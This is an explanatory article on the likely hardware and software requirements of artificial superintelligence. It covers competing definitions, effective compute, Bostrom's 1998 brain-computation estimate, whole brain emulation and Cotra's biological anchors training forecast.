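# The likely components of artificial superintelligence and their hardware and software requirements

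## What superintelligence means and how its hardware and software are counted

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human across most such tasks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote, "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware." Nobody has yet built an ASI, so forecasts of one rest on assumptions about how much computing hardware it would need and what software it would have to run.

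### Two definitions

Even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level below superintelligence, has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the definitions forecasters use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work but leaves open which tasks count. Expert surveys instead cover machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and some recent forecasts use top experts as the comparison.

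Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. It could take any physical form, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no single person can, but he did not consider them intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks; the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

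*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its hypothetical test compares an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The ASI should reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because human ability grows with human tools. With modern technology and enough time, they could in principle build an ASI themselves and give it the problem, and then no machine could count as better than people.

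Under this definition AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, is not an ASI, because its skill covers only one domain. A system that matched human experts at everything but never exceeded them would fall between AGI and ASI.

The two bars call for different machines. A single system thinking at human speed could meet Bostrom's if it thought well enough. It might run on modest hardware, and nearly all the difficulty would lie in the software and training. The DeepMind bar also depends on how much work the system does. If "tens of thousands" of experts means 20,000, their work over ten years comes to 200,000 expert-years, and a system ten times faster has to deliver all of it in one year. Either 200,000 expert-level copies at human speed or 4,000 copies at fifty times human speed could do that if the work divided perfectly among them. Real work does not divide perfectly, so the copies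 would also need software to coordinate them. More copies may not help with problems where one exceptional person does better than a crowd. Those problems count too, because Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the best that humans could achieve by any arrangement, including one outstanding individual.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the progression from AGI to ASI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they doubt that humans are general and propose as a target a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. On that view, the ability to learn new skills is the critical component and matters more than how many skills the system has already mastered.

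### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated three ways in which a mind could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on tasks that split into parallel parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or by organising them better.
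- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

The second form is in tension with Bostrom's earlier exclusion of companies. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, the book requires the group's overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Existing firms and universities still fail that test, but a good enough collective could pass it, which brings Bostrom's later view closer to the DeepMind definition.

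Speed and numbers are partly interchangeable. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand parallel minds by handling the parts in turn, without passing messages between minds. But a thousand parallel minds cannot replace the fast one when each step of a task depends on the one before. Quality is harder to quantify, and according to the reading-group summary, nobody has an obvious way to multiply it by ten. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. If so, the cheapest form to build matters most for a forecast.

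### Training a model and running it

Researchers measure computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and call the total "compute". An AI developer uses compute in two different ways.

The first is training. A modern AI model is a neural network: layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, an algorithm shows the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining as the usual first step. The network practises prediction on an enormous body of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the base model. One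 of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The second use is running the finished model, which engineers call inference. A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token takes roughly two FLOP for each weight in use. Reasoning models generate many extra tokens for intermediate steps before they answer. This extra computation, called test-time compute, lets a user get a better answer from the same weights. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a memory store, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

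Until about 2024, most improvement came from larger pretraining runs. The safety report attributes more of the recent gains to later training stages and to extra compute when the model is used. Genewein and colleagues write that these later stages have begun to overtake pretraining as the most expensive part of training. A forecast that counts only pretraining therefore omits a growing share of the relevant hardware.

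The computing power needed to run a model also determines how many copies a company can operate, but estimates of that number depend heavily on the method of counting. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, starts from the chips that OpenAI then had for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. Using that figure and usage data, it estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the model's output would match that of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same output would match only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with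 a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same hardware's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's, 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000.

The 200,000 expert-years of the DeepMind test fall between those two answers. OpenAI had more hardware than it needed in 2025 by the token count, but about half of what it needed by the brain count. Its fleet has grown since that calculation, which assumed the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the figure at 1.7 million by the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute.

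None of these calculations shows that the copies would be good enough. Epoch counts workers only for tasks that the model could already do, and adding more copies could not complete a task that every copy fails.

### Effective compute

Better software makes the same chips go further. If a new training method reaches a given level of performance with a third of the FLOP, its owner is in the same position as someone who kept the old method and tripled the hardware. To capture this, forecasters use a quantity called effective compute:

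effective compute = (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent) × (gain in algorithmic efficiency)

The first two terms multiply to give physical compute. The third is the factor by which software has cut the compute needed for a fixed result since some reference date. Because the terms multiply, so do their growth rates. Genewein and colleagues take hardware price-performance to improve 1.5-fold a year, spending to grow 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency to grow threefold:

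1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for each AI system running today, someone could run more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still divide the cost of a fixed task by at least four each year. A job that costs $1 billion in compute today would then cost about $250,000 in six years.

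The tenfold figure is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, almost exactly the DeepMind number. It also reports 2.5-fold yearly growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, which already includes the improvement in the chips. Multiplying that by a threefold software gain gives about 7.5-fold a year for the industry as a whole. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, which gives fifteenfold with the same software gain. Tenfold is therefore a fair middle figure, but the right figure for a given forecast depends on whether it concerns the world's stock of chips or a single training run.

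The software term is by far the least certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Some of the gain may also appear only at large scale. If so, the three terms are not independent, and a slowdown in spending would slow measured software progress too.

Effective compute measures an input rather than capability itself. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether tenfold growth in effective compute leads to steady gains in capability, exponential gains, or something in between.

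### What digital minds gain from more compute

More compute widens several differences between digital and biological minds, most obviously speed. According to the reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, electronic components can run some ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A whole system gains far less speed than its individual components, as the fifty-fold thinking speed in the 2027 forecast suggests. Current language models also take in several books in seconds.

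The skull also limits the size of a brain, while engineers can keep enlarging a computer's working memory, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet. An operator can duplicate a trained system exactly, with everything it has learned, which has no human counterpart. The operator can then pause the copies, move them to better hardware or restore them from a backup. A second copy of an AI expert needs only the chips to run it on, whereas training a second human expert takes decades. Copies can also learn from stored records of what other copies saw and did, and identical copies can even share weight updates directly.

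Digital hardware also has drawbacks. It may in principle use more energy than analog hardware like the brain's. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that narrow communication forces people to form deep, abstract models of the world, and that machines with fast connections may never need to. Faster thinking would not shorten processes such as chemical reactions or clinical trials.

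### The software parts and four pathways

Software requirements are harder to count than chips. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence? (2016)* draws a short list of them from research on human experts. An experienced firefighter usually uses pattern recognition to identify the type of fire at once and know what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, such as rescuing a person trapped in an awkward spot, the firefighter uses mental simulation, imagining different ways to attach the harness and working out what each would do to the person's body. Both skills improve with practice, but only when feedback shows what went wrong. Weather forecasters become good because they soon see whether their forecasts were right, while intelligence analysts often never learn whether theirs were. AI developers need counterparts to these: learning from data, a model of the world to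 plan with, and a reliable source of correction.

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways by which such parts might take AI from human level to ASI. Scaling means using larger models, more data and more compute, with methods much like today's. A paradigm shift would replace or substantially extend those methods, for instance with a new architecture or way of learning. Agent collectives would combine many human-level systems into an organisation more capable than any member. In recursive improvement, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. The pathways can run in parallel and reinforce one another, but only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to fit a trend.

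Ten cases follow, each with a bearing on one assumption or component.

| Case | Assumption or component |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 1998 estimate | Hardware equal to a human brain, with software modelled on it |
| The Biological Anchors report | The compute needed for training |
| AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent | Perfect prediction and planning, with no limit on hardware |
| OpenAI's prediction-error record | Learning from very large datasets |
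| AlphaZero and the proofs of open problems | Search combined with reinforcement learning |
| Yann LeCun's proposed architecture | World models, which predict the effects of actions |
| Richard Sutton and David Silver's proposals | Learning that continues after deployment |
| Experiments with teams of agents | Coordination among many copies |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, data centres in the US and China | The supply of chips, power and money |
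| A study of Anthropic by METR, an AI evaluation group | AI that speeds up AI research |

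## Bostrom's 1998 estimate: the computing power of a brain and software copied from it

The human brain is the only system known to produce human-level intelligence, so early forecasters compared computers with it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain, and projected when supercomputers would reach that speed. He proposed developing the software by using neuroscience to find out how brains learn, then building machines on the same principles. On this basis, he argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

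### Counting a brain's operations

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Bostrom multiplied four rough figures: 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal.

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations a second, counting each transmitted bit as one operation. He thought the result was close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program might reproduce the group's effect without simulating each neuron. But the exact timing of signals sometimes matters, and a simulation with steps of one millisecond instead of ten would need ten times as many operations. Bostrom didn't raise his estimate to allow for this because he thought his other inputs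 were too high.

Bostrom's lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to reproduce. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.

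10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. That allows each neuron only 1,000 a second, probably too few to simulate a real one. The estimate depends on very efficient programs that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time.

The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of this calculation. Moravec scaled by size, but the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give only 10^12. An earlier version, which Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, did scale by neuron count and came to 10^13. Bostrom defended the extrapolation by arguing that natural selection has probably optimised edge detection well because it is a basic task, so the cortex (the brain's outer layer, which does most high-level thinking)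 should contain at least as much redundancy as the retina.

### From operations to dates

Bostrom used a form of Moore's law in which processor speed doubles every 18 months, though the latest data in 1997 suggested 12 months. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 would take about six doublings, or six to nine years, and Bostrom gave dates of 2004 to 2008. For the upper figure he gave 2015 to 2024, which fits the 17 or so doublings needed to reach the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have machines like these. He trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, so the later dates extend the trend beyond the period for which he considered it good evidence.

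Bostrom did not expect memory to be the limit. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. A synapse stores perhaps one byte, so 5 × 10^14 synapses would need 5 × 10^14 bytes, and a typical machine capable of 10^17 operations per second would have 200 times that much. Moravec's lower estimate of 10^14 operations per second leaves no spare memory, because 10^14 synapses at one byte each would need 10^14 bytes. Bostrom replied that a program able to simplify whole groups of neurons would save memory as well as time.

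### How the hardware forecast turned out

Supercomputers passed both figures on schedule. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10^17. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 edition of TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second. That is almost 1.5 million times the 1997 record, an average of one doubling every 17 months. Since Fugaku, the top speed has doubled only about every 30 months, although the ranking usually omits the clusters that companies build for AI.

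It is harder to say whether either figure was the right target. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One adds up the operations needed to model neurons and synapses, as Bostrom did. Another scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec did. A third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The last infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves around.

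Carlsmith found the first method's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and saw less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and noted that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers. These are all estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and the minimum could be far lower because the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's. Carlsmith also warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

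Other estimates cover a much wider range. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used a measure of communication to estimate 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered how much biological detail a simulation might have to include. Grace (2015) lists the three levels of detail that participants at the roadmap's workshop found most plausible, with estimated requirements from 10^18 to 10^25. The table converts each estimate into Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 FLOP per second each.

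| Estimate | Basis | FLOP per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith | More likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 |
| AI Impacts | Communication within the brain | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 10 to 340 |
| Bostrom | Every synapse, no redundancy | 10^17 | 100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Network of simplified spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 |
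| Sandberg and Bostrom | Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Cell chemistry | 10^25 | 10 billion |

The chip figure comes from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which puts the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100s at over 10^20 FLOP per second. The AI company xAI had that many in its first Colossus cluster. Such a cluster has the processing speed of 100,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate, or 1,000 by Bostrom's upper figure. AI chips reach these speeds with 16-bit numbers, while the supercomputer ranking uses more precise 64-bit arithmetic, so their speeds are not directly comparable. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, which is more than the level Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. Only the two most detailed simulations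 in the table require more processing speed than this.

Grace pointed out in 2015 that if computers passed the brain's speed and nothing much followed, then hardware could not be overwhelmingly important. Computers passed the lower figure in 2005 with Blue Gene/L, which did not lead to human-level AI, and nobody at the time had software that could have used it for that purpose. The evidence from the upper figure is less clear, because AI improved enormously in the years around when computers passed it. Those improvements came from trained networks, which need their hardware mostly for a purpose that the 1998 calculation left out.

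Bostrom's judgement about memory no longer holds. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a current American supercomputer. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold. El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes of memory for each operation per second. A machine with the same proportions that performed 10^17 operations a second would hold about 3 × 10^14 bytes, less than one byte for each synapse in Bostrom's estimate. For simulations of mammal brains, memory capacity and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits.

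The largest simulation so far ran into both. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. The model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's 22,680 computing nodes to fit. On 18,432 nodes it sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. The simulated neurons send each other huge numbers of messages averaging 357 bytes, but the machine's network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes.

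### Copying the brain's way of learning

For software, Bostrom rejected the approach of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent over a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He wanted a machine that would learn as a child does. It would need a few learning rules, an adequate starting architecture and a rich supply of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide the input, so the open problems were the learning rules and the architecture.

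Most artificial neural networks of the 1990s learned by backpropagation, as today's do. This algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct values, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error and adjust its weight accordingly. Bostrom doubted this method for two reasons. It worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but training time rose steeply with size. It also required someone to supply the correct value for every output, and he could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few well-defined tasks. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, was more realistic and perhaps easier to scale, but would need to be combined with learning by reward and possibly with rules not yet discovered. He guessed that the brain uses only two or three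 learning rules.

The architecture worried him more. If evolution had built a separate and intricate circuit for each mental ability, engineers would have to copy them all. Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt this:

- Cortex can change jobs. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area developed sensitivity to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch, and other regions often take over after damage early in life.
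- Cortex looks much the same everywhere. Its layers, cell types and connections are similar across regions and even across species, as one would expect of a general-purpose learning device.
- Humans outgrew other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards, too short for natural selection to write much specific content into the new tissue.

Moravec reached a similar view from the size of the genome. An insect's few hundred million bits of DNA are enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons. Humans have only a few billion bits for 10^14 synapses, or one bit for tens of thousands of them, so most of the detail of the connections has to come from growth and experience.

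An obvious objection is that whales have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom answered that a small difference could explain this, perhaps an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships. He also conceded that some older parts of the brain have no substitute. For example, people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts. Plasticity is good evidence that the cortex learns most of its specialised structure, but much weaker evidence of how it learns, which an engineer would need to know. Bostrom estimated that neuroscience would supply the answer in about fifteen years, or 2012, but called this "a wild guess".

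### What happened instead

Neuroscientists had not found the answer by 2012. In 2020 Carlsmith described the understanding of how brains process information as extremely limited, and reported that the experts he interviewed kept returning to this point. Better instruments might not be enough. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip. They could observe and alter every signal in the chip, and they found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not reveal how the chip organises its processing.

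Capable AI came from backpropagation, at a scale Bostrom had thought it could not reach. Today's networks have billions of adjustable connections, and developers train them on thousands of chips in parallel. Ordinary data supplies the feedback that had seemed to be missing. When a network has to predict the next word of a text, the correct value is the word that actually follows, so nobody has to label the data.

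Bostrom was right that systems that learn from data would overtake hand-written knowledge, but wrong about where their learning rule would come from. The rule that worked was the one he had called biologically unrealistic, although artificial neurons do descend from a simplified model of real ones that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. His argument from the uniform cortex has held up better. Engineers now use much the same network design for text, images and sound, and training creates the specialised parts.

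Neuroscientists now also borrow from AI. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neuroscientists who use gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure behind modern AI, to fit models of real neurons to recordings, and who use neural networks to trace cells through microscope images. Moravec foresaw another feature of present practice. He expected large computers at a factory to train programs on big data sets and developers to copy the results into many smaller machines, each "born" fully educated.

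### Whole brain emulation

A more literal way to copy the brain is whole brain emulation, which would scan a particular brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

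Emulating a brain requires a record of its neurons' activity, a map of their connections (a connectome), and a computer model that reproduces both, probably with a simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as even a minimal emulation only if it has nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and timing fine enough to capture individual pulses.

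Progress towards copying software from a brain has gone furthest in small animals. Since 1986, researchers have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and simulated worms now reproduce some basic behaviours. Researchers have also mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, and models built on that map correctly predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

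Cost explains part of the gap. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at that price, and $86 billion even at $1 a neuron. AI is reducing the labour. For example, a system called PATHFINDER sped up the checking of traced neurons 84-fold on one kind of image.

Activity may be harder to capture than wiring, because a laboratory can preserve dead tissue and image it for as long as necessary but has to record activity from a living brain. The best simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in the worm, and they are usually too slow to catch individual pulses. For people, researchers would have to infer each cell's behavior from its shape and chemistry. They hope to learn the rules for this in small animals, and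 one study of mice has shown that the size of a synapse predicts its strength.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP per second and one to three petabytes of memory. In 2005 Bostrom calculated about 2 × 10^19 for a detailed simulation in real time. The first Colossus cluster nominally exceeds that speed. The requirement could be far higher, though, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs; the 2008 roadmap's estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

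The simulation on LineShine, for example, has as many neurons as a person, but Feng and colleagues had no human connectome to work from. They estimated the connections between regions from brain scans and drew the individual synapses at random from those statistics, so the model has no one's memories or skills. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. It reproduces patterns of resting activity in healthy and epileptic brains, which may be useful in medicine.

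### From a human level to superintelligence

Matching a brain would produce human-level AI, and Bostrom argued in his 1998 paper that the step from there to superintelligence would be short. A few doublings of hardware speed would turn a human-level program into what he then called a weak superintelligence, similar to the speed superintelligence of his later book. An emulated brain on a fast enough computer would also be a weak superintelligence. He also expected AIs to pass on skills by copying and to help design better AIs.

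The argument from speed assumed faster processors. Supercomputers now get faster mostly by adding processors, which helps a single mind only if its work can be spread across them. Feng and colleagues found that a whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. A half-size model ran only about 5.7 times as fast on eight times as many, because the computation no longer took long enough to cover the time spent passing messages. More hardware can therefore speed up a brain-like model considerably, but with diminishing returns, and it can always be used to run more copies.

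In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had set out "the case for" superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Emulation is unlikely to produce it by then, since the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain emulation as probably a few decades away. That leaves trained networks, which need computing power for training as well as for running at the speed of a brain. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took a billion times as many to train.

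## The Biological Anchors report: the computing power needed for training

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a trained model to do anything intelligent. Training takes a huge number of tries, and each one requires running the whole model. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that the computing power needed depends on the size of the model and how long each try takes. A million tries at an hour-long task require far more computing power than a million tries at a one-second task.

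In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to train very powerful AI and when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She described the report's numbers as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing it, but the report became the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

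The report is about transformative AI (TAI), not superintelligence. Epoch AI's summary defines a transformative model as one that, running in many copies, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had in mind a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. An AI that could replace most office workers, or do the hardest parts of scientific research, might have that effect without outperforming the best human experts.

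### From running a model to training it

Cotra calculated the training requirement by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model means three or four words. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected engineered systems to be less efficient than evolved ones.

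The number of data points needed depends on the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights). Neural networks of a given type perform a roughly constant number of operations per parameter, so a model of this size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Cotra estimated from theory and past training runs that the number of data points needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8.

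Cotra was most uncertain about the middle term, which she called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience a model must accumulate before a developer can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The developer can tell at once if the model's task is to predict the next word, but may need years if the task is to run a research project. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

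Her first argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and the standard training algorithm is far less efficient. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Humans probably owe their efficiency to natural selection, which tested each small change over a generation. Training a model to learn equally well might therefore require months or years of experience per data point.

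But developers might find ways around this. They could train a model to imitate experts, reward good intermediate steps, or break a long task into short pieces. Skills learned on short tasks might also carry over to long ones. Cotra used a simple calculation to show that the effective horizon depends heavily on how much of the training data goes to short skills. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest skills, 80% of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. It rises to 4.4 years if the share is 20%.

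Her formula gives the following result for a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds:

data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

training FLOP = 10^16 × (3.2 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38

Cotra's own median for long horizons is 10^38. This differs slightly from the product of single figures because she combined a range of values for each input.

### The six anchors

Cotra applied this formula to short, medium and long horizons, which gave her three "neural network" anchors. She based three more on other biological quantities.

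The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since nobody had built transformative AI with them, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

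The evolution anchor covers all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since the first neurons. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, with 10^21 such animals alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds this gives

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

In the genome anchor, the model still needs about as much computing power to run as the brain and has a horizon of years, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design such a compact model, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step instead of 100 or fewer. She found the genome more useful for estimating how much of the training would need long horizons.

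| Anchor | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 1.7 weeks) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

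Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twenty times the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy, so Cotra was right to adjust the figure.

### When developers could afford it

Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on tasks lasting days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to make such training affordable. As Epoch AI summarises them, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

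Under these assumptions, the training run for the medium-horizon anchor would become affordable in about 2045. Cotra started from a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP in total. By 2045, prices would have halved eight times, so a dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP. Spending would have reached its cap, about $400 billion if the largest economy produced $40 trillion a year, which would buy 4 × 10^31 FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, the lowest she allowed for this anchor.

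Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

A computer that performed 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 100 days would be fast enough to run about 350 million copies of the finished model at human speed. If the copies were as good as experts and could work together effectively, the computer that trained the first transformative model might already be large enough to run a system that met DeepMind's definition of ASI.

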